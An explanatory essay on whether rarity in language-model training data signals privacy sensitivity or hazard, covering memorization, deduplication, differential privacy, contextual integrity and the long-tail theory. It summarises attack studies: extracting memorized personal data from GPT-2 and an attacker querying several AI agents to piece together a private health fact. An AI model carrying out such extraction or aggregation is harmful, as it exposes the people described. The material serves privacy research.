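# Does rarity in training data track sensitivity or hazard?

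## The question, and what "rare" can mean

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Its developers train it on a corpus, a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web. Some of those documents contain things that a model should not pass on, such as a private person's phone number or a technical step that would help someone cause mass harm. No one can read the whole corpus, so finding the risky parts requires a proxy, a quantity that a computer can measure in place of risk. Privacy researchers often use frequency, because a detail that occurs once in a billion pages looks more like a secret than one that occurs on every tenth page. Whether this intuition holds depends on what "rare" means, since the word covers several quantities, and the same text can be rare by one and common by another.

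### How a model learns from a corpus

Developers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. This lowers the loss, which is the sum, over all tokens, of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this first stage, pretraining, from later fine-tuning on smaller collections, which more often contain text that nobody meant to be public.

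Models lower their training loss in large part by learning general patterns, such as grammar, common facts and the usual format of an address. But *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) observes that the ideal solution to the training task would be to learn the exact continuation of every passage, and models do this for some passages. Memorization is a model's dependence on a particular training example, beyond what it would have learned from the others. For example, a model can name the capital of Rhode Island because a great many documents do, whereas it can complete a stranger's name with the right phone number because of the few pages that contained it.

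Extraction means getting a model to output a string from its training data. Carlini and colleagues did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They had it generate a large amount of text, selected 1,800 samples that looked memorized, and confirmed that more than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text. One contained a person's name, address, email, phone number and fax number. Membership inference means telling from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. It reveals less than extraction, but Smith and colleagues note that when the training data consists of hospital records, just knowing that a text was among them can reveal something about a patient.

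A correct output does not prove memorization, because even ten tokens of encyclopaedia prose are sometimes predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the openings of Wikipedia passages to OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training corpus is public. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages in its training data, and about a quarter as often for comparable passages outside it. Failure to extract a passage also proves little, because a model can retain a trace of a text that no realistic number of prompts would bring out.

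### What three defences act on

Deduplication removes repeated copies of text from the training data. Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee that adding or removing one unit of data, such as a document, changes the distribution of trained models by no more than a set bound. A content filter uses a keyword list or classifier to remove training text based on its content.

Deduplication, one of the three, treats repeated data as risky rather than rare data. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence of garbled advice on wedding design 61,036 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. Deduplication removes such repeats and leaves alone any passage that occurs once. Privacy is only part of the motive. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), duplicates concentrate the training data on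 a few areas of text, and removing them usually gives a model broader coverage.

Content filters ignore how often something appears in the data. The filter used for C4, for example, removed words on a prohibited list regardless of how common they were. Differential privacy (DP) comes closest to assuming that rarity tracks sensitivity. Its bound is the same for every unit of data, but it limits learning most when information appears in only one unit, because a model can still learn something that appears in a thousand documents. Carlini and colleagues write that DP training often reduces accuracy partly because the model loses the "long tails of the data distribution."

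In privacy research, a definition from Carlini and colleagues makes explicit the idea that rarity signals risk. A string is "k-eidetic memorized" if some prompt can extract it from the model and it appears in at most k training examples. They set no value of k at which memorization becomes harmful, but wrote that "smaller values are more likely to be so". Five years later, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) adopted the definition and also treated memorization at low k as more likely to be harmful. Carlini and colleagues noted that the name of an unreleased product is an exception, because it is still secret even if it appears many times in a company's private documents. They treated this as a special case and studied small k, but how special it is depends partly on what one counts.

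### Five measures of rarity

Training count is the number of times an exact string occurs in the training data. A standard tool for finding it is a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, so that identical passages end up side by side. The count depends on the unit counted and the length of match required. Carlini and colleagues count documents instead of occurrences, so a string that appears a hundred times in one document and nowhere else has a count of 1 (k = 1). *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* contrasts two rules for deciding whether a text was in the training data. One looks for a shared run of 50 characters. The other, from the makers of Llama 3, looks for a shared run of eight tokens, a test that a stock phrase can easily pass.

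Near-duplicates make it hard to count how often a document appears. Lee and colleagues show two C4 pages that advertise flights in identical prose, one from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik. Counted as whole pages, each appears once in the training data, although a reader would call them the same page. Fuzzy deduplication catches such pairs by comparing the short word sequences that documents share. Lee and colleagues cut each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and estimated, for each pair, the number of runs in both documents divided by the number in either. Pairs that scored high then had to pass a stricter comparison of their full text. One resulting cluster in C4 held 250,933 documents. *FOLD* (2026), which describes a faster system for the same task, lists edits, formatting changes, boilerplate and reordering among the reasons exact matching fails. Fuzzy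 matching can also pair documents wrongly. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), which describes a multilingual corpus, reports that this happened with long documents and that the method was dropped for anything over 6,000 characters.

Researchers can measure how much a near-duplicate should count. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) planted artificial 100-token passages in training data, along with altered copies, and estimated how many exact copies would have produced the same degree of memorization. A copy with ten tokens replaced was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model, and one with half its tokens replaced was worth 0.13 to 0.19. They then searched SlimPajama, a corpus already deduplicated by document. A sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average 3,000 more within ten edits, and over 20,000 within fifty. If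 the effects add up, the 3,000 close variants alone are worth about 1,800 exact copies, more than the 1,000 actually in the corpus.

Even a generous matching rule compares only wording, so two sentences that say the same thing in different words each have a training count of one.

Fact frequency is the number of training documents that state the same fact, in whatever words. Nobody can count it directly, so researchers approximate it. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) records an occurrence whenever the two things that a fact connects appear in the same sentence. By that rule, "Marie Curie never visited Chile" would count towards any fact connecting Curie and Chile. The rule would also miss a birthplace given in the sentence after the person's name.

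Facts are also hard to count because texts refer to the same thing in different ways. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the football team "the Bills" or "the team", as Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) point out in *LMEnt*. They labelled every person, place or thing mentioned in English Wikipedia with its identity, using hyperlinks, software that matches names to entries, and software that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. Of about 400 million mentions, 310 million involved the software for pronouns and descriptions. Searching by these labels kept precision above 97%, while string search fell as low as 27%. Labelling the 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight high-end processors. OLMo 2 was trained on more than a thousand times as many tokens, so fact frequencies for full-size corpora remain rough.

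It is also unclear whether counts of a person's different names should be added into one total. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues asked models the same question about the same person under different names, such as Pelé and Edson Arantes do Nascimento. In a preliminary test, one model answered correctly under one name and wrongly under the other for 23.7% of the pairs. Accuracy correlated with both the frequency of the particular name and the person's frequency under all names, so a single total leaves out part of what predicts accuracy.

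How often a fact appears in training data mostly reflects how much people write about its subject. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the corpus of an OLMo 2 model. A few, such as the United States and France, appeared very often, while the great majority appeared far less. Larger countries tended to get more mentions (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales). This kind of prominence has no evident connection with harm.

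Domain share is the fraction of the training data that concerns one subject, such as virology. The structure of a corpus sometimes provides a first estimate. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) lists the Pile, a public corpus, as a compilation of 22 smaller datasets, and some of these correspond to a field. For ordinary web pages, a classifier has to assign the subject, so the share depends on how it separates virology from, say, veterinary medicine. The share also combines very different documents, since a pamphlet on hand-washing and a protocol for growing a pathogen both count toward virology. A small share can still be a lot of text, as 0.01% of ten trillion tokens is a billion tokens, enough for about ten thousand books.

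There is little direct evidence on how a domain's share of the training data relates to memorization. The closest evidence concerns languages rather than subjects. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that, within a group of similar languages, models tend to memorize more from the languages with less training data. Because this pattern appears among similar languages, memorization of a small domain may depend on related text elsewhere in the training data as well as on the domain's size.

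Atypicality is how unlike the rest of the training data an example is. One way to measure it is to train many models, some with the example and some without, and compare their average loss on it:

self-influence = (loss without the example) − (loss with the example)

An example scores near zero if the other data already make it predictable, but it can score high if nothing else helps to predict it. The score depends on the model as well as the data, and calculating it takes a lot of compute. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 versions of a small language model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records, to get reliable scores for just those records.

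Their results show that self-influence can understate the risk to records with near-copies. Mean self-influence was 1.41 for records with no close copy and 0.50 for records with four slightly altered copies, because the models learned mostly from the copies and the original added little. Yet when Meeus and colleagues gave the models the questions, the answers matched the originals about five times as closely for the copied records as for the unique ones (0.363 against 0.070 on a standard measure of overlap). Self-influence also cannot distinguish a secret from noise, because a garbled line of text is as unlike its surroundings as a password.

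Counterfactual rarity is how few people have, or would soon have, a piece of information without a given source, regardless of how often it appears in the corpus. The term comes from *Information hazards*, a post written for Convergence Analysis. Its rule of thumb is that people who may come across dangerous knowledge should first ask how potent the information is, meaning how many people it could affect and how badly, and then how counterfactually rare it is. The fact that nuclear weapons are possible is extremely potent information, but everyone knows it, so hiding it would achieve nothing. A new way to engineer a virus would be both potent and rare.

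No search tool can measure counterfactual rarity. According to the post, it depends on factors such as how much specialised knowledge the discovery takes, how counterintuitive it is, and what incentives people have to look for it or share it. Assessing these takes judgement, and experts may disagree. Document counts are a poor substitute because a paper can be free to download and have almost no readers. Counterfactual rarity doesn't account for harm, so the post pairs it with potency.

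### One corpus, five rankings

In an invented corpus of a million documents, one message on a local forum contains a man's private mobile number. A shop's web template still includes its former owner's home phone number, which appears in 5,000 page footers. A software log contains an expired session code of 32 random characters. Ten thousand documents explain, each in its own words, that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Three virology papers describe, also in different words, a laboratory detail that makes a dangerous virus easier to grow.

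| Item | Training count | Fact frequency | Domain share | Atypicality (self-influence) | People who have it or soon would |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number posted once | 1 | 1 | 8% (local forums) | 0.60 | 200 |
| Number in footers | 5,000 | 5,000 | 15% (shopping) | 0.01 | 3,000 |
| Random code | 1 | 1 | 3% (software logs) | 0.90 | 0 |
| Textbook fact | 1 per wording | 10,000 | 4% (school science) | 0.00 | 1 billion |
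| Laboratory detail | 1 per wording | 3 | 0.02% (virology) | 0.20 | 60 |

Four of the five items tie for rarest by training count, including a random code and a textbook fact that any schoolchild may know. The only common item is somebody's home number, which appears in footers. By fact frequency, the textbook fact is common too.

Domain share gives a quite different order. The laboratory detail is the rarest item by a factor of more than a hundred, and both phone numbers look ordinary, because forums and shops make up so much of the web. Atypicality ranks the random code as rarest and the posted number second, ahead of the laboratory detail, because the papers containing that detail read much like other methods sections. Counterfactual rarity swaps the posted number and the laboratory detail, because some 200 friends, relatives and forum readers have the man's number, while perhaps 60 specialists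 know the laboratory detail.

### The test of a proxy

A proxy works if ranking items by it also ranks them by risk. In the invented corpus, the two phone numbers and the laboratory detail can do harm, while the expired random code and the boiling point of water cannot. A working proxy would therefore rank the first three above the other two. None of the five measures does. The code alone makes every ranking wrong, since it ranks first or ties for first on four measures and ranks second on domain share. Five hand-picked items show only that rankings by rarity and by risk can differ. Finding out how often they differ in real data requires experiments.

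A proxy can fail by flagging harmless items or by missing dangerous ones. Removing a harmless item takes a little useful knowledge out of the model, while a dangerous item that stays in may reach someone who should not have it. If a developer flags everything stated in fewer than ten documents, the rule catches the posted number and the laboratory detail, but it also flags the random code for no benefit and misses the home number in the footers.

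Moving the cut-off does not help much. To catch the home number, the developer would have to flag facts that appear in as many as 5,000 documents out of a million, and very few facts are more common than that. A rule based on training count would also flag too much. Lee and colleagues found only 7.18% of C4's tokens inside a repeated passage of 50 tokens or more, so flagging every passage of that length that occurs only once would cover roughly nine tenths of the corpus.

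## What makes information sensitive or hazardous

Testing whether frequency tracks risk requires a definition of risk that does not depend on frequency. The most influential account for personal information is by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, and the usual starting point for dangerous knowledge is a typology by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Both predate large language models, and in both, risk depends on where information goes and what happens as a result.

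### Sensitive information

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that anyone who gathers or passes on information should follow the norms of the setting it came from. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. On this view, privacy is different from secrecy, because the patient can tell the doctor everything without losing any privacy.

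Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every flow of personal information by five features: the subject (the person it concerns), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, confidence or a judge's warrant. A change in any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. When a court puts its paper files online, the words stay the same, but readers no longer have to visit the courthouse, so far more people can be recipients.

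Information is therefore sensitive if its flow to the wrong recipient would wrong or harm the person it concerns. The same string can be sensitive in one flow and harmless in another. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, likewise counts sending accurate data to the wrong recipient as a violation, even if nothing has leaked in the information-theoretic sense.

Nissenbaum presumes that breaking a norm is wrong unless further argument shows otherwise. That argument must weigh the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. For example, doctors may report infections to health officials against a patient's wishes because healthcare aims to prevent contagion. She concedes that some established norms may simply suit the powerful, and that many new practices have no older practice to compare them with. Training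 a public language model is arguably one of these, since anyone could eventually receive the information. Even so, *The danger of contextual integrity*, which criticizes the theory, accepts that it may now be the leading account of privacy among legal scholars and computer scientists who work on policy.

### Secrets that many people know

In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) turned contextual integrity into a requirement for models. To preserve privacy, a model must reveal secrets only in the right contexts and to the right people. A developer would therefore have to know where each secret may be shared, which passages contain it, and who already knows it (the "in-group"). They argue that text alone is seldom enough to determine any of this.

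In their main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob replies with a question about custody of her children, and later texts the news to Charlie. If a developer deletes all of Alice's messages, Bob's messages still reveal the divorce. Deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob would still leave Bob's text to Charlie, which Alice had no part in. The question about custody is the hardest to catch, because it reveals the divorce only to a reader who knows when people usually discuss custody.

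The in-groups in their other examples range from one person to several hundred. A password file has an in-group of one. When an employee of the energy company Enron emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance, the in-group was three. A company may give its credit card number to more than a hundred staff. More than 300 journalists worked for over a year on the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, before publishing anything. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is "no one number k" of people beyond which shared information stops being sensitive.

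Their k counts people, while the k in "k-eidetic" memorization counts training examples. The conclusion also applies to training examples, because everyone who knows a secret may write about it. The journalists' emails would have mentioned the investigation many times in different wordings, so its fact frequency would have been high while it was still confidential.

Sensitivity also changes with time. The journalists eventually published their findings, but their sources' identities have to stay secret indefinitely. A corpus collected before publication would still mention each the same number of times afterwards, even though the findings would no longer be sensitive.

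### Hazardous information

In *Information hazards* (2011), Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition is broad enough to cover film spoilers and knowledge that helps a rival candidate win a job. For training data, the part about enabling harm matters most. In this narrower sense, hazardous information is true information that can enable someone to cause serious harm to others.

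Bostrom separates data hazards from idea hazards. A data hazard is specific data that creates risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without details. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and merely demonstrating that such a bomb works can encourage others to try to build one.

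A genetic sequence is a string, so a search tool can look for copies of it, and it is useful only if a model reproduces it almost exactly. A loose paraphrase conveys all of an idea, whatever the wording, so training count is a poor measure of how often a corpus contains that idea.

Information can be hazardous even if it has not harmed anyone, because a hazard is a risk. A Convergence Analysis post explaining Bostrom's definition gives the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology, which can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. But there must be some specific reason to expect harm, and the post advises against applying the label to all biological research. By that standard, a document should not be called hazardous just because it belongs to a small field such as virology.

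Sensitive information usually threatens the interests of the person it describes, while hazardous information often describes no one and endangers whomever its reader decides to attack. A patient can therefore consent to the publication of a diagnosis, but no one can consent to the publication of a weapon design on behalf of all its possible victims. The two kinds of information also differ in who should not have them. Even a neighbour who would never hurt anyone should not read a patient's file, whereas a pathogen's genetic sequence is dangerous mainly if it reaches someone with both the skill and the wish to misuse it.

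Information can be both sensitive and hazardous. Bostrom mentions a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when they will be home, and this personal information enables a crime. Sensitive information can also affect people other than its subject. Nissenbaum points out that patients who do not trust their doctors to keep information confidential may avoid treatment, which also puts other people's health at risk.

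### Four hard cases

Neither Nissenbaum's five features nor Bostrom's definition includes how often information appears. Frequency could still be a useful proxy, just as a smoke alarm detects fire from particles in the air, which are not part of the definition of fire. Its usefulness depends on how well it identifies sensitive or hazardous information in actual cases, and four kinds of case are especially hard to classify by frequency.

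Suppose that thirty relatives spend a month in a group chat discussing a cousin's treatment for addiction, sending 400 messages about it and often quoting one another. If the chat entered a training corpus, the fact would appear often, and so would some of the exact sentences. The family's norms would still forbid anyone to tell the cousin's employer. Even a secret that everyone concerned already knows can do harm when someone states it openly. Bostrom calls this a recognition hazard and illustrates it with two men in a small room who both pretend not to notice that one of them has passed gas.

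By contrast, a meaningless random string, like the expired session code in the invented corpus, is rare, but disclosing it wrongs no one. Nissenbaum discusses a similar category, "data primitives", which are raw signals such as the electrical pulse from a mouse click. They engage no privacy norm until someone interprets them, just as a mark in wet sand reveals nothing until a tracker recognises it as an escaped prisoner's footprint. Similarly, you can't tell from a random code alone whether it has expired or still opens a bank account.

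Some dangerous facts are widely known. Newspapers around the world have reported since the Oklahoma City bombing that a common fertiliser can serve as an ingredient in a bomb. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security responded by proposing to register people who bought large amounts of the fertiliser, which would restrict the material but not the information. One more copy of a well-known fact may add little to the danger, although Bostrom warns that drawing attention to even known ideas can do further harm. The fact is still dangerous, but a rule based on frequency would class it with harmless facts such as the boiling point of water.

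The last kind of case is an obscure fact that is of no use to a criminal and concerns no living person, such as the number of steps in a lighthouse demolished in 1911. It may appear in only one parish newsletter, so neither training count nor fact frequency distinguishes it from a secret.

Ranking the four items by frequency gets the order wrong, because the two risky items are common and the two safe ones are rare. Frequency may work better in ordinary cases. But all four examples rest on the assumption that the risk lies in a single item, which makes the task easier than it really is.

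### When harmless pieces combine

Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. At a party, a priest mentions that the first person to confess to him admitted to a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and says that he was the first person to confess to him. Anyone who hears both remarks can identify the murderer, though neither remark is enough alone. *MosaicLeaks* (2026), which studies how AI agents' web searches reveal private information, calls this the mosaic effect, citing Pozen (2005).

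Simple arithmetic explains why common details can single someone out. In a city of 200,000 people, suppose that 1% are nurses, 2% arrived within the past year and 0.5% speak Finnish at home. Each description fits at least a thousand people. If the three are independent of one another, the expected number of people who fit all of them is

200,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.2

A blog post about a Finnish-speaking nurse who has just moved to the city probably describes one identifiable person, even though each detail is ordinary on its own.

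Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this kind of combination with AI agents. They divided the data needed to infer a private fact among several agents, so that none could work it out alone. In one scenario, the first agent could match customer numbers to names, the second could match the numbers to purchases, and the third held insurance claims. An attacker who questioned all three could learn that John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and was probably worried about his heart. When the agents' only defense was to reason step by step before answering, the attacker obtained the private fact in over 60% of such cases. Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan in advance, so an attacker without one would probably do worse.

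In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a search program only the names and main affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had consented. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the program collected an average of 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, while human experts found about 15. Some of these facts were stated outright on a web page, while others were what Chen and colleagues call aggregated mosaic information, which no single source contains. For example, an anonymous user posts a masked email accepting their first paper at a security conference, and elsewhere praises the food near campus in a post that shows their city. If the city has one university, the conference's public list of papers can reveal the user's name.

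Most people would be harder to profile than researchers, who leave an unusually detailed trail online. The danger came from the open web rather than from what the models had memorized. Without web search, DeepSeek V3 produced about three claims per person, and none was correct. Removing rare personal details from training data would therefore do little to prevent profiling through web search.

In a separate survey by Chen and colleagues, 60 people rated aggregated profiles as more invasive than inferences from a single source, but disagreed widely about whether investigating public information violates privacy at all. These answers are compatible under contextual integrity. Nissenbaum says that ten people who each glance once into a shopper's trolley affect privacy differently from one company that records all ten trips.

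Correct answers can exaggerate how much a set of records gives away, because some are lucky guesses. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, separates the two with a formula:

score = L × R + G

Aggregation, which means combining public records to infer private facts, is a real risk, but a study that counts only correct answers may overstate it. Some correct answers are supported by the public record, and others are lucky guesses. Al Ameen wrote 128 questions about the private affairs of sixteen invented companies and gave the public records to six readers, four of which were language models. No reader correctly answered 56 of the questions. Always choosing the most common answer would have earned most of each reader's score.

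Harmless pieces of information can also become hazardous when combined. According to Al Ameen, state actors and business rivals read organisations' public records to infer facts such as a dependence on one supplier. Such facts could help someone disrupt an organisation's work. Nissenbaum argues that the moral standing of a whole does not derive from its parts, and gives the example of a fertiliser bomb, whose ingredients are individually innocent.

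*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit definition, applying the idea to a chain of actions instead of a set of facts. It defines a compositional privacy harm by three conditions: each step is lawful by itself, each step is necessary for the harm, and the chain as a whole takes information out of its original setting, against that setting's norms, with a real effect on the person.

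In an example from KC and colleagues, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell insurers about her old diagnosis. She tells a chatbot she fears the cancer will return, and the chatbot stores this in its memory. Later she asks it to help with an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital check-ups and a career break for health reasons, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. A search of the form for rare strings would find nothing, because people often write about hospital check-ups. KC and colleagues offer a legal argument without experiments and leave open which combinations of details cause the most serious harm in practice.

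Counting combinations of facts instead of single facts fails for two reasons. First, there are too many to count, since a million facts form about 500 billion pairs and far more groups of three. Second, the pieces of a mosaic typically come from different documents, so no document contains the whole combination. This is also true of almost every harmless combination, so the count can't distinguish between them.

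### Why secrecy makes some information rare

Despite these cases, there is good reason to expect some link between rarity and sensitivity. Brown and colleagues write that atypical training examples are "more likely to represent privacy risks", but do not argue for it. The most likely explanation is that people hold back information that could hurt them. Doctors swear to keep their patients' conditions secret, colleagues avoid asking about one another's salaries, and people get angry at friends who gossip about their troubled marriages. Owners of valuable or dangerous knowledge protect it on a larger scale, with non-disclosure agreements, guarded buildings and counter-intelligence. As a result, fewer people know the information and fewer write it down. A randomly chosen person's psychiatric diagnosis, for example, will usually appear on fewer pages than their job title.

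The link is weak in practice because secrecy is only one cause of rarity. Most rare facts are rare because hardly anyone cares about them, like the steps in the lighthouse. Training count in particular can help very little, because about 93% of C4's tokens lie outside the repeated passages that Lee and colleagues counted. By the standard rule for conditional probability,

P(sensitive | unrepeated) = P(sensitive) × P(unrepeated | sensitive) / P(unrepeated)

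Even if every sensitive token were in unrepeated text, so that P(unrepeated | sensitive) equalled 1, unrepeated text would be only 1/0.93, or about 1.08, times as likely to be sensitive as text picked at random. How often a fact appears may be a better indicator of sensitivity, since many passages that occur once restate well-known facts in new words.

Secrecy also has its main effect before anyone collects the data. A secret that its owner keeps completely never appears in the data, so no filter needs to find it. Most sensitive information in a web corpus is there because someone failed to hold it back or never tried to, and once it is public, its owner has little control over how often others repeat it.

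Leaks are the clearest example. The Enron employee sent his wife's social security number to one colleague, but it is now in a published collection of the company's emails that researchers use as training data. People can also repost private information on purpose, by copying a conversation onto a public page or by doxing (publishing someone's personal details to expose them). As more people join in, the fact frequency rises and so does the harm to the victim.

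Public records can spread sensitive information without anyone breaking a confidence. Officials publish court judgments and other records because law or custom requires it, and commercial data brokers copy them. Nissenbaum cites evidence that people still have strong expectations about how such records should be shared, even for a fact as mundane as whether someone voted in the last election. People also have to give out some sensitive details repeatedly in ordinary life. For example, a software developer may put a home address and phone number on a project page so users can get in touch, without expecting a language model to output them to strangers.

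Trying to keep a text secret can even make it more common. Bostrom describes *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former British intelligence officer, as rather dull, but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Brown and colleagues propose judging text by the intentions behind it instead. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant to be fully public, which would exclude a leaked email no matter how many websites had copied it. They admit that such text is still hard to separate from the rest of the web.

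## Why models memorize atypical examples

Rarity may be linked to privacy risk through how models learn, as well as through secrecy. If models depend most on their atypical training examples, the people described in those examples may be the most exposed. The main theory of why models depend on such examples comes from research on classifiers, which assign a label to each input, such as "bird" to a photograph.

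### The long-tail theory

Classifiers often label 95% to 100% of their training examples correctly but only 50% to 80% of new ones. They can also learn labels that researchers assigned at random. In classical theory this is a fault, because fitting every oddity in the training data should not help with new examples. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner often has to memorize oddities to reach the best possible accuracy.

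His argument starts from how real data is distributed. A class such as "bird" contains many subpopulations, such as different species, birds in flight or on a branch, and birds seen close up or from far away. A few are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail. A training set of n examples will therefore include some subpopulations only once and others not at all.

Suppose a training set contains a single photograph of a kiwi, a flightless bird that looks little like other birds. Going by the rest of the data, a classifier might label it a hedgehog, so to get it right the classifier has to memorize that this picture goes with "bird". If about one photograph in n shows a kiwi, memorizing the label can improve accuracy on new photographs by roughly 1/n, because the classifier will now recognise other kiwis. Feldman calls such useful examples atypical, and uses "outliers"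 for examples that gain nothing from being memorized because nothing like them will come up again.

Each kiwi and each outlier appears exactly once in the training set, so a learner can't tell the two kinds apart from the data. If it ignores examples it has seen only once, it will fail to learn the kiwis. To learn them, it must memorize the outliers too.

The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If someone has labelled the kiwi "hedgehog" by mistake, no other picture in the data can correct the error, so memorizing the label is the learner's best option as long as most labels are right. But thousands of other sparrows show what the label on a mislabelled sparrow should be, so memorizing that mistake is unnecessary and can do harm.

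Feldman defines the memorization score of example i as a difference between two probabilities:

mem(i) = P(correct label for i, after training with i) − P(correct label for i, after training without i)

The "correct" label is the one in the training data, even if it is wrong. Training is partly random, for instance in the model's starting parameters, so each probability is the share of training runs that produce that label. If 95% of classifiers trained with the kiwi photograph label it a bird, and 10% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.85. An ordinary sparrow photograph scores close to zero, because classifiers can learn its label from the other sparrow photographs. Self-influence makes the same comparison using loss instead of the probability of the correct label.

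### How much accuracy is at stake

Suppose that a training set has 100,000 examples, and that 10,000 subpopulations appear in it exactly once, each with a true frequency near 1/100,000. Together they make up this share of all future examples:

10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.10

If the classifier is always right about these subpopulations after memorizing its one example of each, and always wrong otherwise, then memorizing raises its accuracy by ten percentage points. If it would otherwise guess blindly among ten equally common labels, it would be right one time in ten, so memorizing would raise its accuracy by nine points.

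The assumption that each frequency is near 1/100,000 is generous. A subpopulation that appears once may be much rarer than that and have appeared by luck. Feldman's main theorem allows for this. For examples that appear once, it gives

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (number of these examples that the learner gets wrong)

where τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in n examples. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation and E stands for the average over subpopulations, then

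τ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

The factor α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance of appearing exactly once, so τ is an average of the frequencies weighted by that chance.

Feldman calculated τ for a Zipf distribution, a standard model of long-tailed data in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the training examples are the only one from their subpopulation. If there are ten labels, a classifier that does not fit these examples is about seven percentage points less accurate than the best possible learner, whose error is about 15%.

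Failing to memorize increases error only if the data have a long tail. If every subpopulation were either common or so rare that it would almost never recur, τ would be close to zero and memorizing the single examples would barely reduce error. The theory also requires that learning one example helps with others from the same subpopulation. Feldman shows that this holds for some simple learning methods and argues that it probably holds for neural networks. His model of the data is too abstract to test directly, but it predicts that removing certain single training examples will cause errors on similar new ones.

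### Which images classifiers memorized

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for such examples in three collections of labelled images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet (a larger collection of photographs). They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of the other collections, giving each model a random 70% of the images. For each image, they then compared the models trained on it with those that weren't. Retraining without each image in turn would have taken millions of training runs.

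Memorization was common except on MNIST, where the digits look much alike. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3, and 18,099 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. Images with scores near zero were clearly typical of their class, while those with scores near one were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled.

Removing the memorized 32% of ImageNet reduced accuracy on new images by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random. The memorized images therefore contributed more to accuracy than a random set of the same size, even though they included errors. But the difference of 0.8 points is modest, and we cannot tell from it which of the memorized images helped.

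Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs in which a memorized training image raised the chance of a correct label for a particular test image by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test images, and 774 of these got that much help from only one training image. When Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images, on which accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%. This is good evidence for Feldman's theory, since it shows that single training examples can help a model label particular test images correctly, as he predicted.

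Feldman and Zhang's 1,015 pairs do not show how many memorized images are useful. The pairs contain at most 1,015 different training images, under 6% of the 18,099 that the models memorized. Some of the strongest pairs were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which inflates the count. But the test set of 10,000 images was also too small to reveal every benefit. A kind of picture that makes up one in 50,000 has only about an 18% chance of appearing in it. Feldman and Zhang did not count the mislabelled images, so the rest of the memorized images could be errors, outliers or atypical cases whose benefit the test set was too small to show.

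### Rare words in language models

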